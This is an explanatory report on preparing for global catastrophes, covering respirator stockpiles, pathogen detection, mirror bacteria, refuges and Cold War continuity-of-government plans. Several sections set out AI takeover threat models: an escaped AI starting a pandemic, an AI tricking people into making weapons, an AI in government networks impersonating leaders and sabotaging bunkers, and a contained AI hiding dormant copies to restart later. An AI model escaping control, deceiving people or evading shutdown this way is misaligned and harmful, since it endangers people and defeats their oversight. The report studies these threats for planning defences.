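All sources together would meet about a fifth of the need. There would probably be a shortage even if the weaker figures are wrong, because the highest estimate of supply is below the lowest estimate of need. About 5 million of the 7.1 million respirators are in private workplaces, and the government has no ready way to collect them.

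The last row is more encouraging. The national stockpile alone, at about 440,000 respirators, could probably protect the people needed to make and deliver more, including some postal, telephone and energy workers. In an emergency it might be best to give these workers the first masks, even ahead of some hospital staff, though that would be very hard to defend in public.

Poorer countries may face a larger problem, because most respirators come from China and the US, and because a large share of adults are vital workers in places where most families grow their own food. A stockpile sized for American power station workers, for example, would have protected few of Liberia's rice farmers.

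### Working without enough masks

Mulhall and colleagues recommend five measures for a country that is caught unprepared:

- **Share out the masks.** Officials would collect respirators from businesses that could close and send them to the riskiest vital jobs, such as food processing. People who work outdoors or alone might manage with N95s.
- **Change the workplace.** Employers would add fans, filters and ultraviolet lamps, and keep shifts apart. Each worker would need at least ten times as much clean air as the best current standard provides.
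- **House workers on site.** Crews would live where they work, so that they couldn't catch the disease at home or on the way in.
- **Protect the people most at risk.** Many farm workers share transport and have no sick pay, which gives them a reason to work while infected. A ban on cutting off households' water and power would also help people stay at home.
- **Prepare for services to fail anyway.** Local plans could include engines that run on gas from wood, deliveries of water by lorry or cart, and shortwave radio.

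During the Covid-19 pandemic, some employers housed workers on site for a month at a time at water-treatment works, electricity sites and factories making materials for protective equipment. In some cases a second crew quarantined at home before taking over. On-site housing suits a control room with a few dozen staff better than a meat plant with thousands. Crowded housing can also spread disease, as it did among migrant farm workers, so a badly run scheme could be worse than having no scheme.

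The five measures would cost little before a crisis, since most of the spending would come only if one began. But they lack evidence, because the researchers interviewed eight people and ranked the options in a workshop without testing how much any measure would reduce infections.

### Masks where people work

The Federation of American Scientists proposes requiring any operator of critical infrastructure that receives federal emergency funding to store at least one reusable respirator for each critical employee. A respirator takes up about as much space as a large coffee mug, so a business with fewer than 50 staff could keep its whole supply in a cardboard box. Workers could also use the respirators during wildfires, which would give them practice wearing them.

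Storing masks locally also makes it easier to give each person one that fits. CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* stresses knowing which models employees have already used in a fit test, which checks for leaks around the edge. An employer can easily find this out. A central warehouse posting 30 million masks to people's homes could not match each mask to its wearer's face, and would depend on the postal service still running.

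Progress since then has been slow. The Center for Health Security (2024) called for a substantial national stockpile of reusable respirators, but when Snyder-Beattie spoke in October 2025, he knew of only one large government order, from the US Department of Defense. Coefficient Giving has since confirmed that it funds ProEquip, an organisation working to stockpile masks for critical workers. In 2026 ProEquip was still working towards a stock large enough for the whole US.

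US regulators have made smaller changes that could help. In November 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health explained that owners of stockpiled respirators should check whether they still work by taking 40 at random from each production lot and putting them through three laboratory tests (Occupational Health & Safety, *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators*, 2026). Regulators have also proposed dropping the medical check that workers must have before using some respirators (Occupational Health & Safety, *Respiratory Protection*, 2026). The proposal covers N95s and loose-fitting powered respirators, but not the tight-fitting elastomeric masks that Snyder-Beattie's plan relies on.

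### What a month's warning is worth

Suppose the number of people who have caught a new disease doubles every three days, and scientists detect it when 0.1% of the population has had it. Ten more doublings would raise that share about a thousandfold, to the whole population, in 30 days. The warning would therefore come about a month before everyone had caught the disease. In reality the spread would slow near the end because fewer people would be left to infect.

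Hospitals may miss a disease that looks like flu or causes no early symptoms. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Coefficient Giving funds, therefore reads the genetic material in wastewater from more than 20 places in the US and looks for anything unusual. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 it would be able to detect a pathogen once about 1% of a population had caught it. That would leave six or seven doublings, or 20 days, before everyone was infected. Detecting the pathogen at 0.1% would require roughly ten times as much sampling and give ten more days of warning.

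Twenty or 30 days is not long enough to develop a vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year, and an international effort aims to reduce this to 100 days. But people could gain time by staying at home. If this raised the doubling time from three days to nine, ten doublings would take 90 days instead of 30. People could stay at home only if vital workers kept them supplied, and those workers would need masks. Early detection is therefore much more useful to a country that already has masks in store, because a country without them would spend much of the month trying to buy some.

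### When the environment itself infects people

Masks and staying at home work well against a disease that passes from person to person. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, might not need people to spread. Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form for its DNA and the same form for its proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. It could then persist in soil and dust, and the wind could carry it indoors.

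Snyder-Beattie put the chance that a release of mirror bacteria would be catastrophic at more than 10% but not above 80%. He did not expect them to take over the soil, where they would find little to eat, but thought traces of them might be almost everywhere. Living with them would be like living without an immune system. Most of the scientists who once wanted to make mirror bacteria now oppose doing so. He thought their opposition had reduced the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria to perhaps 0.25%, down from 1–2%.

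Several parts of the plan would fail or become much harder:

- The double protection from masks would disappear. Nobody can put a mask on the wind, so a factor of 100 would remain 100. That might be enough if the outdoor air held only traces, but nobody knows.
- People at home would no longer be safe, because the air and dust that came in could infect them.
- Antibiotics would run short. Everyone would have to take them daily for life, and the entire US output, including drugs for farm animals, would cover about 10% of the population.
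- Crops might die, and people would then need the gas-fed protein plants that Richards studied, with masked workers to build and run them.

Clean indoor air, now a useful extra, would therefore become a necessity. One option is glycol vapour, which kills airborne microbes and is used in theatre fog machines. In experiments in the 1940s, it reduced microbes by a factor of about 10,000, but Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of only about 30 in an ordinary building, because fresh air keeps diluting the vapour. He considers it very safe but wants more research on breathing it for long periods. Another option is to blow air in through a dense filter, so that air flows out through any cracks rather than in. About 60% of American houses have heating fans strong enough for this. In rough early tests, his colleagues made air about 30 times cleaner using little more than tape and towels.

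A factor of 30 is well short of the target of at least 1,000. The fans would also stop in a power cut, so people indoors would depend on power station workers, who would need their own clean rooms. Swiss and Finnish bomb shelters already filter their air, but they have room for only about 0.2% of humanity.

The plan is therefore strongest against diseases that spread only between people, which are less likely to cause extinction because they would probably miss some isolated groups. It is mostly untested against mirror bacteria, which might reach those groups too.

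### Fit, meals and sleep

Snyder-Beattie says the mask he demonstrated would fit 90% of faces without training. If so, three million of 30 million workers would need a different size or model. Beards break the seal, and some people can't wear tight masks for religious or medical reasons. The Federation suggests keeping a few powered respirators for them.

These masks are harder to wear for long shifts. Moisture collects inside them, and speech is hard to understand, which matters in a control room. Snyder-Beattie says health workers dislike them, while the Federation reports that workers prefer them to N95s in risky settings. Both could be true if people tolerate the discomfort only when they feel in danger. When Snyder-Beattie described the plan, he had not yet worn a mask for a full working week, although his team intended to try. Coefficient Giving is also looking for someone to develop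 a very cheap device that measures particles inside a mask, because most wearers cannot tell whether theirs leaks.

The mask also has to come off for meals. Suppose a worker wears a mask with a factor of 100 for an eight-hour shift but removes it for 24 minutes, or 5% of the time, in equally contaminated air. The worker then inhales

0.95 × 1/100 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

of what an unmasked person would, so the real protection factor is about 17. A much better mask, with a factor of 10,000, would raise it only to 20. If the air in the canteen were 30 times cleaner, the ordinary mask would give about 90. Once workers have a good mask, their employer would do better to buy air filters for the canteen than to buy better masks, and should stop people from eating together. The same applies to sleep, which is a strong reason to give crews on site separate, filtered rooms.

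### Whether they would come to work

The plan assumes that people would wear masks carefully if infection meant death. They probably would, but fear of dying would also give them a reason to stay at home. Many Liberian farmers stayed away from the fields during the Ebola epidemic, even though Ebola is much harder to catch than measles.

Some workers moved into their workplaces during the Covid-19 pandemic, which shows that some people will make large sacrifices to keep a service running. But Covid-19 killed only a small fraction of those it infected, and these workers could expect to see their families again. In a pandemic that killed half of those it infected, a power-station operator might want to know who was looking after their children and whether the children had masks. Mulhall and colleagues recommend generous pay, good housing and mental-health support for workers who live on site.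 Giving masks to their families might do as much to keep them working, though it would multiply the number of masks needed.

Workers also have to believe that the masks work. Governments could build trust by letting workers use them in ordinary years and by publishing the results of long trials. If the first crews to rely on the masks fell ill, others might stay home, even if the cause was a shared meal rather than a mask failure. No trial has shown how many workers would turn up during such a pandemic, and this may be the plan's largest uncertainty.

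### An attacker who tries again

An attacker can redesign a pathogen to resist a drug, but would find it much harder to make one that passes through a good filter. Masks therefore have an advantage over medicines against an intelligent opponent. They would also work against a second pathogen that followed the first.

Food, power and morale might not last as long. Snyder-Beattie assumes that someone would stop the attacker after the first release, because the world would turn its full attention to finding them. That assumption is reasonable for a terrorist group or a small state, but he accepts that it is less safe for an AI hidden on many servers. Such an AI could trick people into making the next weapon while they thought they were making a cure. It might also combine disease with cyberattacks on the power grid or with armed drones. He says the plan isn't designed to withstand a pandemic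 combined with a nuclear war or another attack that destroys infrastructure.

He thinks the plan would be most useful against a weaker AI under pressure to act quickly, perhaps because it had escaped from its developers and expected a more capable rival to appear soon. Such an AI might start a pandemic even if the attack had only a small chance of success. Good masks for vital workers would lower that chance further and might deter the AI from trying. As with Gruetzemacher's food stocks, this works only if the AI knows about the masks and has something to lose.

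People might also have AI on their side, but Snyder-Beattie doubts that this would make stockpiles unnecessary. A hostile AI could design a pathogen faster than a friendly one could get tens of millions of masks made and delivered, even if the friendly one were more intelligent. A conflict with an AI would also require more people to leave home, such as engineers repairing networks and crews shutting down data centres, so 30 million masks might not be enough.

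## Whether purpose-built refuges add to the shelter that already exists

Masks and emergency food help a society that still functions, while refuges are for when society has collapsed and most people are dead. A small group would survive somewhere safe, then come out and start again. Researchers have argued about this idea since at least 2007, mainly because bomb shelters, submarines and remote islands already give some people similar protection.

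### The case for a small group

Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, made an economist's case that refuges could get people through both a disaster and the social collapse that follows. The disaster kills some people directly, and others die in the collapse as water, power, food and policing fail together. In Hanson's illustration, only one in fifty of those who survive the disaster also survives the collapse.

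Whether a purpose-built refuge would matter depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive a disaster. If they differ little, a disaster will leave either a large population or nobody, and a refuge will almost never change the outcome. If they differ a lot, because some live in remote places or have large stockpiles, a disaster could leave a few dozen or a few hundred people. A refuge might then determine whether humanity recovers or goes extinct.

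Hanson assumed that humanity would need 100 survivors living close together. They might have to hunt and gather at first, but once their descendants could farm and share inventions, they could regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Hanson suggested filling a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since a hundred people can't run an industrial economy. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) quotes Jason Matheny, who considered a delay of thousands of years a small setback compared with extinction. In 2007 Matheny knew of no self-sufficient, permanently occupied refuge meant to guard against extinction.

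Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, sketched a purpose-built refuge. About 150 people, mostly aged 18 to 40, would live underground and far from any city, perhaps in an old mine. The state would draft them at random, as it drafts jurors, and replace them every year or so. The refuge would always be occupied, because a disease that takes a long time to cause symptoms could infect people before they knew they needed shelter. New arrivals would spend at least a few weeks in quarantine. A small nuclear reactor would power indoor farms for decades if necessary, and the residents could seal the doors from inside.

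The yearly rotation would also show how life in the refuge affected people. In the Biosphere 2 experiment, a crew living in a sealed dome ran short of food and oxygen and suffered from depression and factional disputes. Jebari compared the cost of a refuge with that of a nuclear missile submarine, about $2 billion, but acknowledged that it might be ten times higher. For 150 people, that is $13 million to $133 million each.

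Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, list further qualities a refuge should have, including secrecy, a way to monitor the outside world, and seeds, tools and books for rebuilding. People should be able to reach the refuge in an emergency, which makes secrecy harder. Ideally, it would be completely isolated from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space.

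Isolation makes it hard to get rid of heat underground. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If growing crops under lamps turned 1% of the electricity into food, feeding one person would take 10 kilowatts and feeding 150 would take 1.5 megawatts, nearly all of which would become heat. Baum and colleagues suggest piping the heat away, building near running groundwater or in ice, and making food chemically, which uses less energy.

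### How many founders it takes

Hanson's figure of 100 came from genetic studies of how people first settled Polynesia and the Americas. Hey (2005), in *On the Number of New World Founders*, used DNA to estimate the "effective" number of founders of the Americas. The effective number is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety to chance at the same rate as the real one, and it is usually smaller than the actual headcount. *A Three-Stage Colonization Model for the Peopling of the Americas* produced a much higher estimate by adding other genetic data and changing the assumptions about migration. Fagundes, Tagliani-Ribeiro and colleagues (2018), in *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?*, used new DNA sequences from Native American and Siberian people and got a figure in between.

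Other estimates come from people planning interstellar voyages, who need to know how many passengers could found a colony. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year journey to find the smallest crew that always survived. Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, looked for the size of a population that would stay healthy over five generations despite at least one severe catastrophe.

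| Source | Method | Founders |
|---|---|---|
| Hey | DNA | Fewer than 80 (effective) |
| Fagundes and colleagues | DNA | About 250 (effective), possibly up to 4,000 |
| *A Three-Stage Colonization Model for the Peopling of the Americas* | DNA | 1,000–5,400 (effective) |
| Marin and Beluffi | Simulation with controlled breeding | 98 people |
| Smith | Population genetics and simulation | 14,000–44,000 people |

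The DNA figures come from a colonisation that succeeded, and groups of the same size that died out left no descendants to study. The founders of the Americas may also have kept mixing with people from Siberia, which the occupants of a lone refuge couldn't do.

Marin said in Euronews' *how many humans would it take keep our species alive* (2018) that 98 survivors of a global catastrophe could also rebuild the population. But the simulated crew adjusted its birth rate every year and avoided having children with close relatives. When the crew instead followed a fixed rule of about two children per woman, even 14,000 people died out after some 1,300 years. Real survivors might want more children, but they would also face accidents and disease, and they would have no plan or database of relatives.

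The gap between the estimates has since narrowed. *World ships* (2020), which Smith and Marin wrote with two colleagues, treats Smith's highest figures as too high and favours several linked villages of 500 to 1,000 people. In one of its simulations, separate villages started with 1,000 people each, and one still collapsed after a random catastrophe left too few potential partners.

The work needed to survive may set a higher minimum group size than genetic diversity does. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours that settlers have. A larger group can share a well or a workshop, so each person has less to do.

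The number needed strongly affects the case for refuges. In Hanson's model, which extends the pattern of past war deaths, the chance that a disaster leaves fewer than *L* people is proportional to

*L*^0.41.

Hanson put the annual chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people alive at 1 in 500,000. If humanity needs 4,000 survivors to recover, the chance of falling short is about 4.5 times higher, or 1 in 110,000. That would make refuges look more valuable, but it would also mean that a refuge for 150 people couldn't restart humanity on its own. It would need a network of other refuges, frozen eggs or sperm, or survivors outside.

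### Why another refuge might change little

Beckstead, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that much shelter already exists. Switzerland's bunkers reportedly have room for its whole population and food for four and a half months. One American company estimates that 10,000 people have access to its private shelters. The US had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, each of which could typically support more than 100 people underwater for over 90 days. Governments have command bunkers. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples avoid outsiders and already know how to live without industry.

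Beckstead therefore describes a new refuge as a bet that three things will all happen:

1. A global catastrophe occurs.
2. The people in the refuge survive it.
3. They help civilisation recover when people outside could not have managed without them.

The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. A catastrophe that kills everyone outside a refuge will often kill the people inside too, and one that a refuge can withstand will usually leave many survivors elsewhere. The table shows the product of the three probabilities for each of three catastrophes, using invented numbers.

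| Catastrophe | It occurs | Refuge survives | Refuge is decisive | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | 4% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0036% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 70% | 3% | 0.063% |
| Takeover by a hostile AI | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.001% |

With these numbers, the pandemic accounts for 93% of the refuge's value. A stronger bunker would add almost nothing in a nuclear winter, because the refuge already survives nine times out of ten and rarely makes a difference. In an AI catastrophe, the refuge rarely survives, and an AI still in control would rarely let the occupants rebuild.

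Beckstead doubted that the people in a refuge would be the only survivors, even after an engineered pandemic. An attacker would have to make a special effort to infect uncontacted peoples, for example by spraying a pathogen from aircraft. He thought it more plausible that the people in the refuge would be the only ones able to rebuild an advanced civilisation. They might also be better organised than scattered survivors, because they would have food, tools and skills in one place.

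The existing shelters have serious weaknesses. Swiss bunkers stand empty until an alarm, submarines run out of food and have mostly male crews, and uncontacted peoples have little resistance to common diseases. But these weaknesses differ, so a single catastrophe would have to exploit all of them to leave no survivors. Beckstead's case is weaker for a series of catastrophes, which he left out of his analysis. A war could bring the submarines home and empty the bunkers' stores just before a pandemic began.

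### What funders and builders did next

Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, found an earlier version of Beckstead's argument persuasive in *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014). It agreed that the world already had a fairly high level of shelter and that few threats would kill everyone except the people in a bunker. An engineered pandemic might, but there seemed to be better ways to deal with that. The funder's agreement was not independent, because GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of, had paid Beckstead for the research and later hired him.

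Interest in refuges revived in 2022. That January, Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley included them in a list of promising biosecurity projects. None of the four pillars of Snyder-Beattie's more recent plan is a purpose-built refuge. The closest is the proposal to filter the air in ordinary buildings, which would turn millions of homes into partial shelters.

A volunteer group began recruiting for a refuge project in April 2022. It focused mainly on dangers that don't deliberately pursue survivors, so the project was not meant as a defence against a hostile AI. In June a second team began work in Sweden and gave preliminary scores to 17 ideas. Isolated communities, especially on small islands, scored 7.8, sealed and filtered homes 7.0, and an underground bunker 5.3. The team thought a refuge might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

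A likely source of money disappeared that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its charitable fund had listed biological shelters among its interests. The Swedish team's leader later dropped the team's original plan and took up the first group's work. EA Forum's *Refuges*, a directory of posts on the subject, includes a December 2024 estimate that materials for a shelter against mirror bacteria might cost as little as $10,000 per person. It also lists a new venture from February 2025, Survival Sanctuaries, but no announcement of a finished refuge.

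### Islands, shelters, submarines and space

Islands need the least construction. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020) compared 20 island states as refuges from extreme pandemics, using nine measures of their location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. Every country they considered had more than 250,000 people, well above Smith's highest estimate of the founders needed. These islands already have farmers, doctors and working governments, so they would mainly need plans to close the border quickly and manage without imports. *Islands as refuges for surviving* recommends different islands for different risks and budgets, since an island that protects people from disease may not protect them from famine.

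Closing an island's border doesn't protect it against something carried by the wind. The Swiss and Finnish public shelters filter their air and have room for about 14 million people, more than 90,000 times as many as Jebari's refuge. But they don't have years of food, and people who enter after an alarm could bring an infection with them. Keeping even one large shelter permanently occupied and stocked might achieve much of what Jebari wanted without digging a new one.

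The $10,000 estimate for a sealed shelter is far below the cost of Jebari's refuge, but it covers only materials. The shelter is also designed to keep bacteria out for only a few months, which is much easier than feeding people for decades.

In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green propose using military nuclear submarines, or vessels based on them, as refuges. Submarines are mobile, sealed and already in service. To serve as refuges, they would need mixed crews, much more food and somewhere safe to land. In a nuclear war, they would also have military duties.

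A settlement in space would be the refuge farthest from a catastrophe on Earth, but it would protect people only if it could manage without deliveries. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, calculates that a growing settlement of 1,000 people would need about 1,800 tonnes of new and replacement equipment a year. Nobody yet knows whether people could have healthy pregnancies and children in low gravity. Turyshev considers habitats that depend on Earth a credible goal within 10 to 20 years, but concludes that nobody can yet say when a population could live independently. Jebari estimated that a Moon colony of 80 people would cost about $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year, even before it became self-sufficient.

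Turyshev's test of endurance applies to refuges on Earth too. For each essential supply, planners divide the usable stock by the amount lost each year. The refuge can last only as long as the shortest result. A refuge with 30 years of food and two years of air filters would last two years.

### Private bunkers

Harrison Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* collects reports of technology executives making their own preparations. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has built an underground space of about 5,000 square feet in Hawaii, which he calls a "little shelter". The investor Peter Thiel obtained a New Zealand passport and owns a large property there. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in California that he could fly to. According to a book by the journalist Karen Hao, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever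 told staff, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI [artificial general intelligence]".

These places might save their owners, but they lack most of what a refuge for humanity needs. A family and its staff are too few people to start a new population. The owner has to reach the shelter in time, possibly by air while airports are closing, and may arrive infected. The best-known sites are also no longer secret.

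Commercial shelters come closer to serving as refuges because they hold more people. By 2012 the American company Vivos had planned places for 6,000 people, a year's food and a store of frozen sperm and eggs. But a year's food won't last through a long nuclear winter, and nobody lives in the shelters in ordinary times. *The Bunker Fallacy*, a 2024 forum post, argues that people can't have real confidence in something they never use. Owners could partly address this problem by living in their shelters for several months with the doors shut.

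### What a refuge would do on each route from AI

After a nuclear war that AI helped to start, a refuge would probably add little. A 1979 US government report estimated that even an all-out war would leave at least 23% of Americans and 60% of Russians alive after 30 days. Some farming regions in the southern hemisphere could also keep feeding people. A hidden food store might matter if survivors elsewhere fought until nobody had enough, but an armed group holding a grain silo could survive too.

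If power and industry failed worldwide, subsistence farmers would be better prepared than most refuge residents. A refuge could still speed up recovery by keeping engineers, tools and a working community together. An island state could do the same with far more people.

The case for a purpose-built refuge is strongest against a pathogen that people made with AI's help. AI could help them design one that spreads for months without symptoms, and then only shelters that were already occupied and sealed would be safe. Mirror bacteria would strengthen the case. Beckstead counted on uncontacted peoples to survive a pandemic, but they breathe unfiltered air and live on soil that the bacteria might contaminate. The occupants of a sealed refuge might then be among the few people left. They would still eventually need a way to live outside, or to make new filters for as long as the bacteria remained.

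Beckstead put runaway AI among the catastrophes that a refuge could not withstand, because a powerful hostile force could easily kill the survivors. If the AI neither hunted survivors nor ruined the planet, people in remote villages would probably survive too, so a refuge would add little. A refuge could make a large difference if the AI released a pathogen and then broke down or lost control, but it would need the same filters, food and permanent staff as in any other pandemic.

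## What Cold War plans for keeping government alive achieved

Governments built the longest-staffed refuges for their own officials. During the Cold War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union prepared for a nuclear attack that might kill their leaders within half an hour. The attack never came, so nobody knows whether the plans would have worked. But drills, false alarms and the attacks of 11 September 2001 tested parts of them, so the plans provide some of the best evidence on whether states can prepare for catastrophe.

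### Successors, aircraft and bunkers

After an attack, a country needs someone with the authority to give orders and a trusted way to send them. American law has fixed the line of succession since 1947. If the president dies, the vice-president takes over. Next in line are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and then the cabinet in a set order. One cabinet member stays away from the State of the Union address so that someone in the line would survive an attack on the gathering.

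If the president were killed, finding the right successor could take longer than a missile takes to arrive. Declassified records show that President Eisenhower therefore authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. An enemy could no longer prevent retaliation just by killing the president, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

The US Air Force also kept a command aircraft, codenamed Looking Glass, in the air at all times from February 1961 to July 1990. The general on board could send launch orders if the headquarters on the ground was destroyed. Another aircraft, a converted Boeing 747 from the 1970s, stood ready for the president.

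Most of the other preparations were underground:

| Site | Opened | Intended users | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven Rock, Pennsylvania | 1953 | Military commanders | Still in use |
| Mount Weather, Virginia | Late 1950s | Civilian leaders and agencies | Still in use |
| Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado | 1966 | Air-defence and missile-warning staff | Became a back-up site after daily work moved out in the 2000s |
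| The Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia | 1962 | Congress | Closed after a journalist exposed it in 1992 |
| Corsham, Wiltshire | Early 1960s | Britain's central government | Closed in 2004 |

Mount Weather belongs to the continuity directorate of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, according to FEMA's *National Continuity Programs* (2020).

Corsham had room for about 4,000 people in a former stone quarry. If it was destroyed, commissioners in a dozen or so regional seats of government would each have run part of Britain. The Soviet Union also dug deep shelters for its leaders, but its most distinctive measure was Perimetr, a semi-automated system that could guarantee retaliation but could not feed anyone or restore a government. Its rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders by radio.

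### Drills, false alarms and 11 September

American officials could leave Washington when they knew the date in advance. In a 1955 exercise called Operation Alert, Eisenhower and about 15,000 federal employees moved to sites outside the capital. Unannounced tests went worse. In 1977 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, ordered a surprise evacuation drill, standing in for the president himself, and the helicopter took far longer to arrive than the plan allowed.

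In November 1979 a training tape made warning computers show a large Soviet attack, and the president's command aircraft took off without him. Sixteen months later, after a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters "I am in control here" while the vice-president was flying back to Washington. The law clearly placed three other people ahead of Haig in the line of succession, but he got the order wrong under pressure.

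The fullest test of these plans came on 11 September 2001. According to the official 9/11 Commission report, the White House's request for continuity measures reached the military at 9:59 am, 73 minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center and four minutes before the last hijacked plane crashed. President Bush, travelling on Air Force One, could not reach some senior officials for a time, and the line to the vice-president in the White House shelter kept failing. Leaders in Washington also thought fighter pilots had received permission to shoot down hijacked planes, but commanders had not passed it on.

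Every legal successor survived, and helicopters took congressional leaders to safety. But the system struggled to connect the people in charge, even though the attackers had no means of destroying the government's communications. A nuclear attack would have been much harder to manage.

### Secrets, missiles and citizens

Several sites depended on secrecy that did not last. In 1963 British peace campaigners broke into a regional seat near Reading, copied its documents and handed out thousands of pamphlets describing it. The Greenbrier bunker stayed secret for about 30 years, until the journalist Ted Gup revealed it in the *Washington Post*.

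Better weapons had already made it doubtful that the Greenbrier would work. Members of Congress would have needed around four hours to drive there from Washington, which was feasible when the main threat was bombers that took hours to arrive, but not when it was missiles that took 30 minutes. Cheyenne Mountain's staff were already at work inside it, but Soviet missiles became accurate enough to threaten the mountain itself. From the late 1960s, British planners prepared to scatter small groups of ministers and officials around the country because they assumed that the Soviet Union would find and destroy Corsham.

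The plans offered ordinary people very little. In 1955 a secret British study led by the civil servant William Strath calculated that ten hydrogen bombs would kill 12 million people. Corsham had one place for about every 13,000 people in Britain, and the government never built shelters for the rest, although Switzerland showed that a state could. The subtitle of *Raven Rock* (2017), the journalist Garrett Graff's history of the American programme, describes a plan for the government to save itself "While the Rest of Us Die". Officials' families were mostly excluded as well. Earl Warren, the chief justice, reportedly handed back his pass when he learned that there wasn't one for his wife. Officials, like vital workers in a pandemic, may not turn up if the plan separates them from their families.

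Gruetzemacher cites Graff's book as a reason to doubt that secret plans for a nationwide loss of infrastructure would work. That doubt seems fair when applied to governing after a war, which no state showed it could do. The plans may have been better at deterring an attack, since an enemy could never be sure of killing everyone able to order retaliation. But an enemy also couldn't be sure of escaping retaliation from missile submarines, and nobody can tell how much the bunkers added to deterrence.

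### What would still work against an AI

The cheapest parts of the system are the most applicable to other catastrophes. Successors who are named in advance and live in different places would be useful in any catastrophe that killed leaders. Radios that work without the telephone network or the internet would also be useful, as would paper copies of laws, contact lists and instructions for running power stations by hand.

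Spreading people out only helps if they don't all depend on the same thing. Suppose a country has four successors, each with an independent 50% chance of surviving and staying free. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%.

Suppose there is also a 20% chance that a hostile AI controls the network all four successors need to give orders. The chance that the country has a working leader falls to 0.8 × 94%, or 75%. Adding six more successors would raise it only to 80%. Keeping the original four but adding a separate radio system that worked half the time when the AI controlled the network would raise it to 84%.

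Successors would also have to prove who they were. During the Cold War, the main difficulty was getting a message through, but an AI could convincingly imitate the president's voice in messages to commanders who had no other way to check. It would help if officials knew one another and had codes printed on cards and not stored on any connected computer.

Other parts of the system would fare worse. Radar and satellites can detect a missile attack, which gives leaders a few minutes and a clear reason to move. An AI inside government networks might give no warning. It could read the evacuation plan, find out where each successor was, and interfere with the power or ventilation of a bunker whose location had been known for decades. A plan that depends on an alarm would also fail if people lost control gradually, in what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", because there might never be a day when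 anyone saw a reason to go to Mount Weather.

The threat of retaliation would also lose most of its deterrent effect against an AI. The Soviet leadership wanted to keep its capital, army and population, but an AI with copies in many countries has no capital to threaten, and destroying a city because it housed the AI's servers would mainly kill people. The nearest equivalent is a threat to shut down the infrastructure the AI runs on. Carrying it out would require someone with recognised authority to survive and give the order.

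Gruetzemacher suggests that operators may need standing instructions to shut down infrastructure if they can no longer reach the people in charge. This resembles Eisenhower's advance authority to commanders and has the same drawback. A storm that cut communications could lead operators to switch off a region's electricity, and an AI could cut the communications itself to cause chaos. A safer version might let local operators disconnect data centres on their own authority, but require several people to agree before anyone cut power to homes and hospitals.

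### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Plans to preserve a government usually give a few people more power. In the 1955 exercise, Eisenhower surprised officials by declaring imaginary martial law across the country. Real states of emergency have often lasted much longer than their causes. In 1973 a Senate committee found four declared national emergencies still in force, the oldest from 1933, and about 470 laws that gave the president special powers in an emergency. Congress then passed a law to limit such declarations, but more than twenty years after the attacks of September 2001, presidents were still renewing the emergency declared in response.

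Secrecy makes flaws in these plans harder to correct. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration kept around 100 officials at a time in bunkers outside Washington, and leading members of Congress said nobody had told them. In 2007 Representative Peter DeFazio, a member of the House homeland security committee, asked to read the classified part of the continuity plan, but the White House refused.

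The problem could be worse with AI, because it may be impossible to show that the danger has passed. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might hide dormant copies of itself on ordinary people's devices and restart when the news reported that restrictions were ending. He notes that leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely would be the surest way to prevent this, though he thinks governments are unlikely to do so. Because nobody could prove that no copies remained, a leader who wanted to keep emergency powers could go on using the risk of a restart to justify them.

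He also argues that a recovery which restored services but concentrated power would be inadequate. If people survived an AI emergency under a permanent dictatorship, most of them would have lost their influence over the future, even though this would not count as permanent disempowerment by AI under the earlier definition. Legislators could reduce the danger in advance by making emergency powers expire unless they voted to renew them. This requires the legislature to be able to meet, so protecting it deserves as much attention as protecting the president.

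### What American law now requires

American continuity policy is under revision. On 19 January 2025, the day before leaving office, President Biden issued a National Continuity Policy. The White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025), signed the same day, refers to a "Restricted Principals Committee" that the new policy describes. Two months later, under President Trump, the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) ordered a review of this and all other continuity policies. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) sets requirements for federal agencies' continuity programmes.

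Congress had taken a broader approach in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act requires an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks every ten years and a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. The law requires planners to assume an unusually severe situation in which several kinds of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments are largely unable to function, and the armed forces are too busy to help much.

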